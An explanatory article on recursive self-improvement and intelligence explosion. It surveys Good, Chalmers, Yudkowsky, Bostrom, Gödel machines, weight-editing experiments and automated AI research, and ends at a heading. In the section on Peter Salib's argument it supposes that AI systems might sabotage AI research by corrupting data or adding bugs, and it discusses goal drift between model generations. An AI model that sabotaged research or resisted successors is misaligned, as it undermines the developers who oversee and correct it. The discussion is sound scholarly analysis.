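# Recursive self-improvement and weaker routes to dangerous AI capability

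## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves an AI system, and each gain also increases the ability to make the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could also design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and asks what the "self" in the modern phrase refers to. Good wrote about a single machine, but a present-day AI system has several parts, and an improvement to one of them can take minutes or years to have an effect.

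### What there is to improve

The core of an AI system is a model, a neural network that consists of a long sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called the model weights, determine how the network behaves. They start out random, and a training program then runs the network over enormous amounts of text with the next word hidden. The network predicts the word, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced it. In this procedure, called gradient descent, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂L/∂*w*), where L is the error, ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and η is a small step size.

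A model trained only to predict text learns to continue it. Developers then train the model on tasks, and for coding and mathematics they rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. As Salvaggio describes it, the model produces an answer, a program marks it right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers.

All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, running it or testing research ideas. Developers can buy more compute, or they can find better methods that reach the same capability with less, which is called algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving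 roughly every nine months. AI can now help with the training code, data and practice problems behind such gains, but this work improves the next model and leaves the one that did it unchanged.

A scaffold is an ordinary program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model becomes an agent when it works in a loop, where it can run code, read the output and try again, rather than stopping after one answer. The scaffold is readable text and code, so an agent with access to its files can change it in minutes.

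Improvements to chips take longer to reach AI research, because a factory must first make the chips. According to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *递归自我改进* (2026), OpenAI reports that AI has improved chip designs by up to about 14 per cent in power, performance and area, which chip designers trade against each other. The last part is the research process itself, which consists of choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it and deciding what the result means. Improving this process speeds up work on all the other parts.

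The ability of a modern AI system lies mostly in its weights rather than its source code, so the phrase "an AI that edits its own code" describes it poorly. The code that runs a large model is short and generic, and the same code with different weights gives a different model. An agent that rewrote that code would mostly gain speed. To change what the model can do, it would have to alter the weights, which are numbers that rarely have a readable meaning on their own. The usual way to alter them is to train again.

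In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could improve itself without a training run. They gave models of four sizes graded answers to practice problems and access to their own weights through a programming session. They blocked gradient descent, so every change had to come from code the model wrote. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points with its best edit. That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the length limit unfinished. A model with 9 billion weights, which worked largely by adding random noise, reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Direct editing can therefore improve a model, at least when it has a fault of this kind, but the experiment did not make the process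 recursive. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in the main series, and every session began from the original weights, so no improved model went on to improve itself.

### Several meanings of one term

People have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note for METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguished three uses. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, mean any feedback from AI to AI progress. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, means feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people,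 which they say has not happened yet.

AI development already involves some feedback. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Faster-than-exponential growth is a much stronger condition. Suppose a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient while its staff and computers stay the same. If the laboratory then adds twice as much efficiency each month as it did before, growth is exponential, meaning it continues at a steady percentage rate. If it adds more than twice as much, the percentage rate rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it adds less than twice as much, the rate falls, because good ideas are getting harder to find faster than better methods can compensate.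 In September 2026, they roughly calculated that the feedback was below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but rising.

AI could take over every job in a laboratory and still make slower progress each year, if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find. Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good's use of "unquestionably" for this reason. Progress might also accelerate without full autonomy, with a few people setting the direction for increasingly capable AI researchers. To avoid confusing autonomy with acceleration, Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work and ask directly how strong the feedback is. Their paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas most writers mean self-improvement that speeds up as it proceeds and ends far above human ability.

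The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has also shifted. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the wording used in 28 publications, starting with Good's. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term, tied it to a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself. Clark now separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to the wider usage because in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing a running AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, which is different from automated AI research.

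An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, similarly distinguishes an "easy" kind from a "hard" kind. In the easy kind, AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI systems. In the hard kind, one AI system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The distinction matters because AI systems that built a separate successor would have no guarantee that it shared their aims, a problem human developers already face.

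In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) counts improvement as recursive, rather than merely repeated, when a gain in the system adds to its capacity to produce later gains. An AI that spends a week tuning a database fails this test, however many rounds it runs, because its work improves the database and leaves the AI unchanged. Under this test, the "self" need not be a single program. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as the whole system of AI and the research around it. In its account, that system starts to amplify itself when the feedback crosses a critical strength, rather than when the AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

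### A ladder of grades

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which has the same main title as Wen's survey, is the largest survey of the technical work. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what improves and who checks the improvement. The improvement may be to the system's behaviour while in use (393 papers), its weights through training on material it generated itself (340), the evaluator, meaning whatever mechanism scores the results (318), or the research process (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. A person may review each change, or only audit the results of an automatic check such as a test suite, or the system may generate, check and apply its changes with no human review.

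Nearly all the papers have a person auditing an automatic check, and they study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also change the measure or its own method of improvement. The counts should be read with some care because three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, the search terms shaped the proportions, and leading companies publish only part of what they do.

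What these systems accomplish ranges from trivial to hypothetical. In the simplest case, a model revises its own answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model drafts an answer, critiques it and rewrites it, without changing its weights. This kind of revision is common, and it works best when something outside the model, such as a test that a program must pass, can reveal the error. Without such a check, Chen and colleagues report, revision can make reasoning worse. The gains also don't carry over to the next question, because the model itself hasn't changed. For this reason, 虎嗅网 counts self-improvement as real only if the gains are inherited.

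An agent that rewrites its scaffold keeps its gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, modifies its own code, tests each new version on coding benchmarks and stores it in an archive that supplies the starting points for later versions. Because modifying itself is a coding task, a version that codes better may also be better at making the next modification. However, the underlying model stays the same, and its abilities limit how much a better scaffold can improve the agent.

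The next grade up is partial feedback, in which AI speeds up a laboratory's research by doing part of it, and the gains go into the next model's weights. People still set direction or do some of the steps. This plainly exists, as Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development, under human supervision. According to Favaro and Clark, people's remaining contribution is mostly research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing.

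The next grade is an AI that designs and trains its successor alone, and as of December 2026 public examples cover only parts of that process. The closest example Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the later stage of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the scores and chose what to keep, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal measure kept reaching record highs while the outside score did not improve, and the system, unaided, changed its search to penalize candidates with such highs. But people had fixed the objective and the range of permitted changes, and the system started from an existing model.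 Building a frontier model from nothing, including deciding what to build, is a far larger job.

Companies may be further along than they disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to the company's data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

In the strongest form of self-improvement, called strong bootstrapping, a single system redesigns itself from modest ability to superintelligence with little outside help. This exists only in thought experiments. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes a deliberately unrealistic one, in which a language model replaces one of the basic components of its network with a different kind and somehow keeps its mind intact. The closest thing done in a laboratory is the weight editing by Fan and colleagues,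 which did not change the network's design.

People hold four broad positions on whether AI will reach the remaining levels of self-improvement, and whether it needs to before it becomes dangerous. Some expect one system to redesign itself until it exceeds human ability (the strong view). Others expect the feedback to run through a whole laboratory (the research-automation view), and others expect improvement to stay slow, shared or limited (the bounded view). A fourth group thinks AI becomes dangerous at lower levels of capability, without any such feedback loop. These groups disagree on five questions: what evolution shows about how intelligence grows, whether programs that rewrite themselves keep improving, how much AI already speeds up AI research, whether the gains compound, and whether dangerous abilities arrive before a closed loop does.

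## The strong view: one system redesigns itself past human ability

No system has come close to strong bootstrapping. People who hold the strong view therefore argue from general claims about intelligence and design, and their argument is no stronger than the weakest of these claims.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Written out in steps, the argument is:

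1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no reason to build a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that if people could build a machine with human intelligence, spending twice as much would probably give an ultraintelligent one. He thought that machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell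 us how to keep it under control".

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition. Step 4, which Good left mostly unstated, does not, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing argument in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, with the old one in the place of the people.

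This gives a sequence of better and better machines, but it doesn't determine how intelligent they become. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers. If every gain is 10 per cent instead, the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers.

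### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI, before long.
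2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of any wish to do so. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than some predictions of a takeover in days or months.

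In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

Chalmers's second premise depends on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain doesn't clearly qualify either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, which makes the premise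 look more plausible than it did in 2010. An opponent would have to argue that human intelligence is at or near a limit, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached one.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and within it on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, each machine can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, so after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. The sequence with steady 10 per cent gains satisfies the thesis, while the sequence whose gains halve each time violates it.

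The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these. He replies that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability can have enormous effects, since Alan Turing's ability led to the computer and an average person's leads to nothing comparable. The example is weak support because Turing drew on a great deal of earlier mathematics, and because designing a computer is a different task from designing a mind more capable than one's own.

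The argument needs proportionality to hold only within one class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that the reasoning works for any capacity G, such as programming ability, if having more of G makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G. Other capacities people care about, such as doing science or waging war, would explode only if they rose along with G, and Chalmers considers it an open question how closely they are linked. An AI could therefore become vastly better at programming and improve much less at everything else.

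In 2012, after 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers still called the proportionality thesis "the key issue". He had not proved it, and he described the case for an intelligence explosion as prima facie.

### Seed AI and reinvested cognition

Chalmers noted in passing that a system well below human level in general ability could start the process, if it could improve itself or design better systems. This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's self-modifying "seed AI".

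In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the seed could be far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since a program could be very good at computer science and still poor at influencing people. His upper bound was an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster and with more parallel copies than any human research effort could match, because if that system could not build anything better than itself, people could not either. At the lower end he put the optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster but soon stops helping when run repeatedly on itself. His median guess lay between the two, significantly below the fast von Neumann, and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

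Yudkowsky focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment. A system uses mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work that it can put into further improvements. People have long compounded their gains from agriculture, science and computers, but they could never use those gains to get larger brains or faster neurons. He concludes that an AI able to make the equivalent improvements to itself should grow much faster than human societies have.

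He explains the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each improvement leads to *k* further improvements, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. With *k* = 0.9, progress stops after a total of 10 improvements. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and each later round contains more.

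Speed also depends on the delay between rounds. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its software or rents more computers benefits quickly, whereas one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to prefer quick improvements even when each gain is tiny. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, compounded for a year, multiplies ability more than 6,000 times, far more than a single 100-fold improvement that takes a year.

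Yudkowsky's argument that *k* will pass 1 starts from human evolution. On his reading of disputed evidence, steady pressure from natural selection kept improving the brain without needing ever longer for each gain. Natural selection did not become more intelligent in the process, but a self-improving system would, so it would apply more pressure as it improved. If its first improvements are too small, it runs out of changes it can find and stops. If they are large enough, each one brings more new changes within reach than it used up, and progress accelerates. Yudkowsky calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough" and thinks few systems would stay between the two for long, because a system that keeps improving slowly is already moving towards the point where improvement speeds up. He also thinks there is plenty of room for improvement above human level, since people reason badly in many known ways.

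All of this assumes that the system's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky calls the opposite case the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that *w* units of work return only log *w*. A million units then return about 13.8, and adding those 13.8 to the next million raises the next return by about one part in a million, so reinvestment is practically worthless. Yudkowsky rejects this case because of his reading of evolution, so his argument is only as strong as the inference from evolved brains to engineered software.

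Yudkowsky also expected the explosion to happen inside one project. The first system past the threshold might succeed because of an algorithm that nobody else had, and its improvements might be useless to rivals with different designs. A seven-day lead could then become impossible to close. In his example, the system learns to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom-made ones from laboratories over the internet, and uses them to build molecular machinery. Specialised programs have since reached superhuman ability at protein folding without being generally intelligent, so reaching this milestone did not require a self-improving system.

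The economist Robin Hanson argued against a local explosion in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky granted him one point, that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code. This moved Yudkowsky somewhat towards taking a shared explosion seriously. He later changed his mind about how much the danger depends on self-improvement.

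### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same dispute into a ratio in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets it out, intelligence *I* changes over time at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = O/R

where O is optimisation power, the effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Effort can come from people or from the system itself. Early on, nearly all of it comes from people. If the system's own share grows in step with its intelligence, it eventually outweighs theirs, and O is then roughly *cI* for some constant *c*.

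If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/R)*I*. Its solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*ct*/R), where *I*₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69R/*c*. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, so that R = R₀/*I*, the rate becomes (*c*/R₀)*I*², and *I* reaches infinity at the finite time R₀/(*cI*₀). No physical system can do that, so the formula must break down before then, but growth would be extremely fast until it does. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = R₀*I*, the two factors of *I* cancel, and the system improves by the same amount each month.

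The table shows these cases and two more, all starting from an intelligence of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a month.

| How recalcitrance changes | After 5 months | After 20 months | After 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 2.0 | infinite at month 10 | – |
| Stays constant | 1.65 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | 1.56 | 4.0 | 36 |
| Rises with *I* | 1.5 | 3.0 | 11 |
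| Rises with *I*² | 1.41 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

After five months, the last four cases are so close together that a laboratory with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart. After 100 months, they differ by a factor of several thousand. A short run of successful self-improvement is therefore poor evidence of an explosion.

Benthall suggests that recalcitrance may rise because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search harder for each new one. He also points out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, which matters because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. If *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and Chalmers concedes that his own argument succeeds on some measures of intelligence and fails on others. The ratio is useful for stating the disagreement, but it cannot be used to settle it until somebody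 measures recalcitrance on a scale that matters. Yudkowsky notes that even exponential growth may be slow, since an economy whose productivity rises by less than 1 per cent a year is growing exponentially.

### The Gödel machine

Recalcitrance also depends on how a system distinguishes good changes from bad ones. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described the Gödel machine, an idealized program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite helps.

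The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which can be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever the builders know about the environment, and the utility function, which scores how well the machine is doing. It generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof that switching to the rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds a valid proof, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

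The test is demanding because it compares the rewrite with further searching, so the proof has to account for the chance that a better rewrite might turn up later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each proved rewrite "globally optimal". The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, so a machine with false axioms about the world could prove that a harmful change was useful.

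The machine can easily prove that some rewrites are improvements. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, a short proof may be enough. But the mathematician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over useful rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove. The theorem doesn't show that provable improvements are rare, and Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either where no proof exists.

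The practical obstacles are larger. One is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. A computer executing a billion steps a second would need more than 3,000 years to give that program a single step. The searcher could in principle rewrite itself to run faster, but it would first have to find the proof that allows this.

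The other obstacle is the need for axioms about the environment. To prove that a rewrite will make it more successful, the machine needs formal statements about how the world responds to its actions. These are available for a board game or a sorting routine, but nobody has them for a laboratory, a market or the text of the internet. Whether a neural network with new weights will answer unseen questions better depends on facts that nobody has formalized, so developers train the network and test it instead of proving that it will improve. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine and that large practical obstacles stood in the way of using one to reach AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, relies on coding tests instead of proofs, so a change that passes them is not guaranteed to help elsewhere.

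### Can prediction improve from inside?

Sebastian Benthall, of the University of California, Berkeley, challenges the strong view by focusing on prediction, which nearly every intelligent task requires. He argues that if a system cannot get much better at predicting by changing itself, it cannot cause an intelligence explosion on its own.

Benthall models prediction with Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. The prior, P(H), is the probability the system gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. A system can improve its predictions by calculating the formula more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can also calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose a better prior, because any good reason for changing its prior would have to come from data. Benthall finds no fixed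 limit to improvement through better data, but the system must interact with the world to collect it. He concludes that self-modification alone can improve prediction only so far, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware. He calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

One weakness is that the existence of a limit doesn't show how far away it is. Exact Bayesian calculation is out of reach for most real problems, so practical systems approximate it, and a better approximation can improve them greatly. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen steeply, which suggests that prediction was far from its limit in 2019. Human researchers found those gains by running experiments, so the example shows only that there was room to improve.

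Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument. Another writer had defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program, and by that definition it can only be extremely slow. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could do powerful things in the world without improving in that sense. He defines self-improvement more broadly, to include an AI that earns money to buy more computer time or builds a better chip factory. This definition also helps answer Benthall, but it makes the strong view less distinctive. An AI that has to buy hardware and collect data depends on the outside world at every step, and Benthall expects both to get harder to obtain as the system improves. If he is right, recalcitrance rises and the explosion may never happen.

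### A successor with other goals

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself may have reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. In his view, an AI would have the same reason to worry about a more capable successor. He uses words such as "fear" to describe how a goal-seeking system would act, without claiming that it has feelings.

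Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable one and gives it a copy of its own objective. If that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two AIs become rivals for steel, and the new one is stronger. The first AI could try to avoid this by retraining itself instead of building a second system. But training doesn't reliably produce the goal the trainer intended. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys themselves, which had been useful only for opening chests. Similarly, an AI that values bending metal into clips might retrain itself and end up valuing casting them instead, which would be a failure by its original standards.

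Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and giving an improved system the goals it wants. He expects them to arrive in that order, because ordinary people understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the goals they want. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability if AI systems have any influence over it.

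Good considered a simple version of this objection in 1965, drawn from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe way for an AI to improve itself, but says it is limited and that building chip factories would give people a chance to notice. Proof would give a stronger guarantee. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, so it would reject a successor that it expected to do worse by that standard. Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project should have its AI prove that each change preserves the AI's goals, and expected this to slow the project down considerably. Such proofs are hard to get for a neural network, as shown above.

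Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. But if the first AI+ greatly valued creating still more capable systems, he noted, that one system might be enough to start an explosion. Yudkowsky deliberately set the question of motivation aside. He argued that greater ability helps with almost any goal, and that it makes sense to ask how fast a system could improve before asking whether it would hold back.

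The objection is strongest against a system that decides for itself whether to change, which current systems do not do. Fan and colleagues told models to edit their own weights and the models did so, and at AI companies people decide when to train the next model. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI past human level without help from self-improving systems, and that AI tools with no awareness of their own goals could help them. He suggests that AI systems opposed to this might sabotage the research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Without such sabotage, an AI's reluctance to build its successor would matter only if its developers went along with it.

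## The research-automation view: feedback through a whole laboratory

Most people who now expect recursive self-improvement imagine it happening across a whole AI company rather than in a program that edits itself. Many thousands of copies of a model would do the coding, then the experiments, and eventually decide what to work on. The company would use their work to train a new model from scratch, which would then replace the old one.

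Companies are openly working towards this. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, early 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball expected each leading company's workforce, counting AI agents, to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. OpenAI was aiming for automated research "interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated workforce by about the start of 2028. According to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), it announced the intern on schedule and described it as a system that can carry out well-defined work.

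### One turn of the cycle

A laboratory's work on a new model goes roughly as follows.

1. The company picks a question, such as whether a new kind of practice problem would help the model with long tasks, and assigns compute to it. People still do this. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that it involves settling disagreements and persuading managers, which looks much harder to automate than coding.
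2. Agents design small, cheap experiments to test the idea. People usually set the goal and the measure of success. In an April 2026 demonstration that Favaro and Clark describe in their essay for Anthropic, Claude agents designed every experiment in a safety project, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.
3. Agents write the code and run the experiments. One agent can divide the work among others and supervise them, as Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, observes of products already on sale. People review code, and at Anthropic this has become a bottleneck because there is now so much of it.
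4. Someone decides which results to believe and which ideas to drop. Favaro and Clark think people still do this better than AI.
5. The company combines the changes that worked and tries them on a larger model. Something usually breaks, so engineers and agents find the fault, fix it and scale up again.
6. The company trains the new model in full, which takes weeks or months, mostly of computer time.
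7. People test the finished model and decide whether to use it. If they do, it replaces the old model in every agent, and the next turn starts with more capable workers.

The last step makes the process recursive, because the new model should design experiments, write code and find faults better than the old one. The view predicts that people will hand more and more of these steps to models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, of the research work Anthropic measured, Claude did none entirely on its own as of August 2026.

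An agent in this cycle only has to try a change and measure the result, which is how people have built better models every year. No system in the cycle has to understand itself or prove, as a Gödel machine must, that a change will help.

Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but expects that it could improve itself without them, only more slowly. He argues that important new ideas are rare in AI. His examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Between such ideas, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

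The speedup from extra workers depends partly on how many improvements are left to find. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small gains in existing methods and 200 explore new approaches. He uses a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's methods become about four times as efficient each year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make the methods 40 times as efficient each year. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains, and he gives more cautious figures of 8 times and 4.8 times. The 200 researchers exploring new approaches could test their ideas much faster, but some ideas need data from the physical world, such as recordings for training robots, which software agents cannot collect.

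A laboratory that trains each model afresh also has to make each one behave as intended. Clark illustrates the risk with a technique for doing so that is 99.9 per cent accurate. If the errors multiply from one generation to the next, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody finds and corrects the errors, which becomes more realistic as people do less of the checking.

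### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can speed up its own development through hardware as well as research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, so the same chips give a more capable model. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculation for the same money. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more chip factories. Each loop produces more or better AI, which then does the next round of work.

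The software loop could move fastest because a company can use a better training method without waiting for new chips or factories. Software gains can also enlarge the AI workforce directly. If a company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of its model and finds a way to run each copy with half the compute, it can run 200,000 copies on the same chips. The software loop still has delays, because training a new model takes time and experiments use compute that the company may not have.

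An explosion driven by software alone could stop early if the improvements ran out. Davidson and his co-authors argue that the hardware loops could still produce an explosion, which would start more gradually but could also become very fast. They expect the two kinds to distribute power differently, because a software explosion could happen inside one company, while one that depended on chip factories would involve many companies and countries.

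### From partial feedback to a closed loop

On the research-automation view, partial feedback is an early stage of the same process. *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 alongside the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, divides the process into milestones, and a company would use the system built at each one to help build the next. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. People would still choose the problems and judge the results at this stage. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher with the same advantages in speed and cost. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human researcher.

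Self-improvement therefore has no single starting moment, as Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner.

The steps that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up the whole process. Suppose that choosing problems and judging results takes 5 per cent of the time on a project, and AI takes over the other 95 per cent. If AI does its part 10 times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original time, so it runs about 7 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would run at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. People who hold this view care so much about research taste because a laboratory could get past that limit only by speeding up the human part or handing it to AI.

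### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways this could go.

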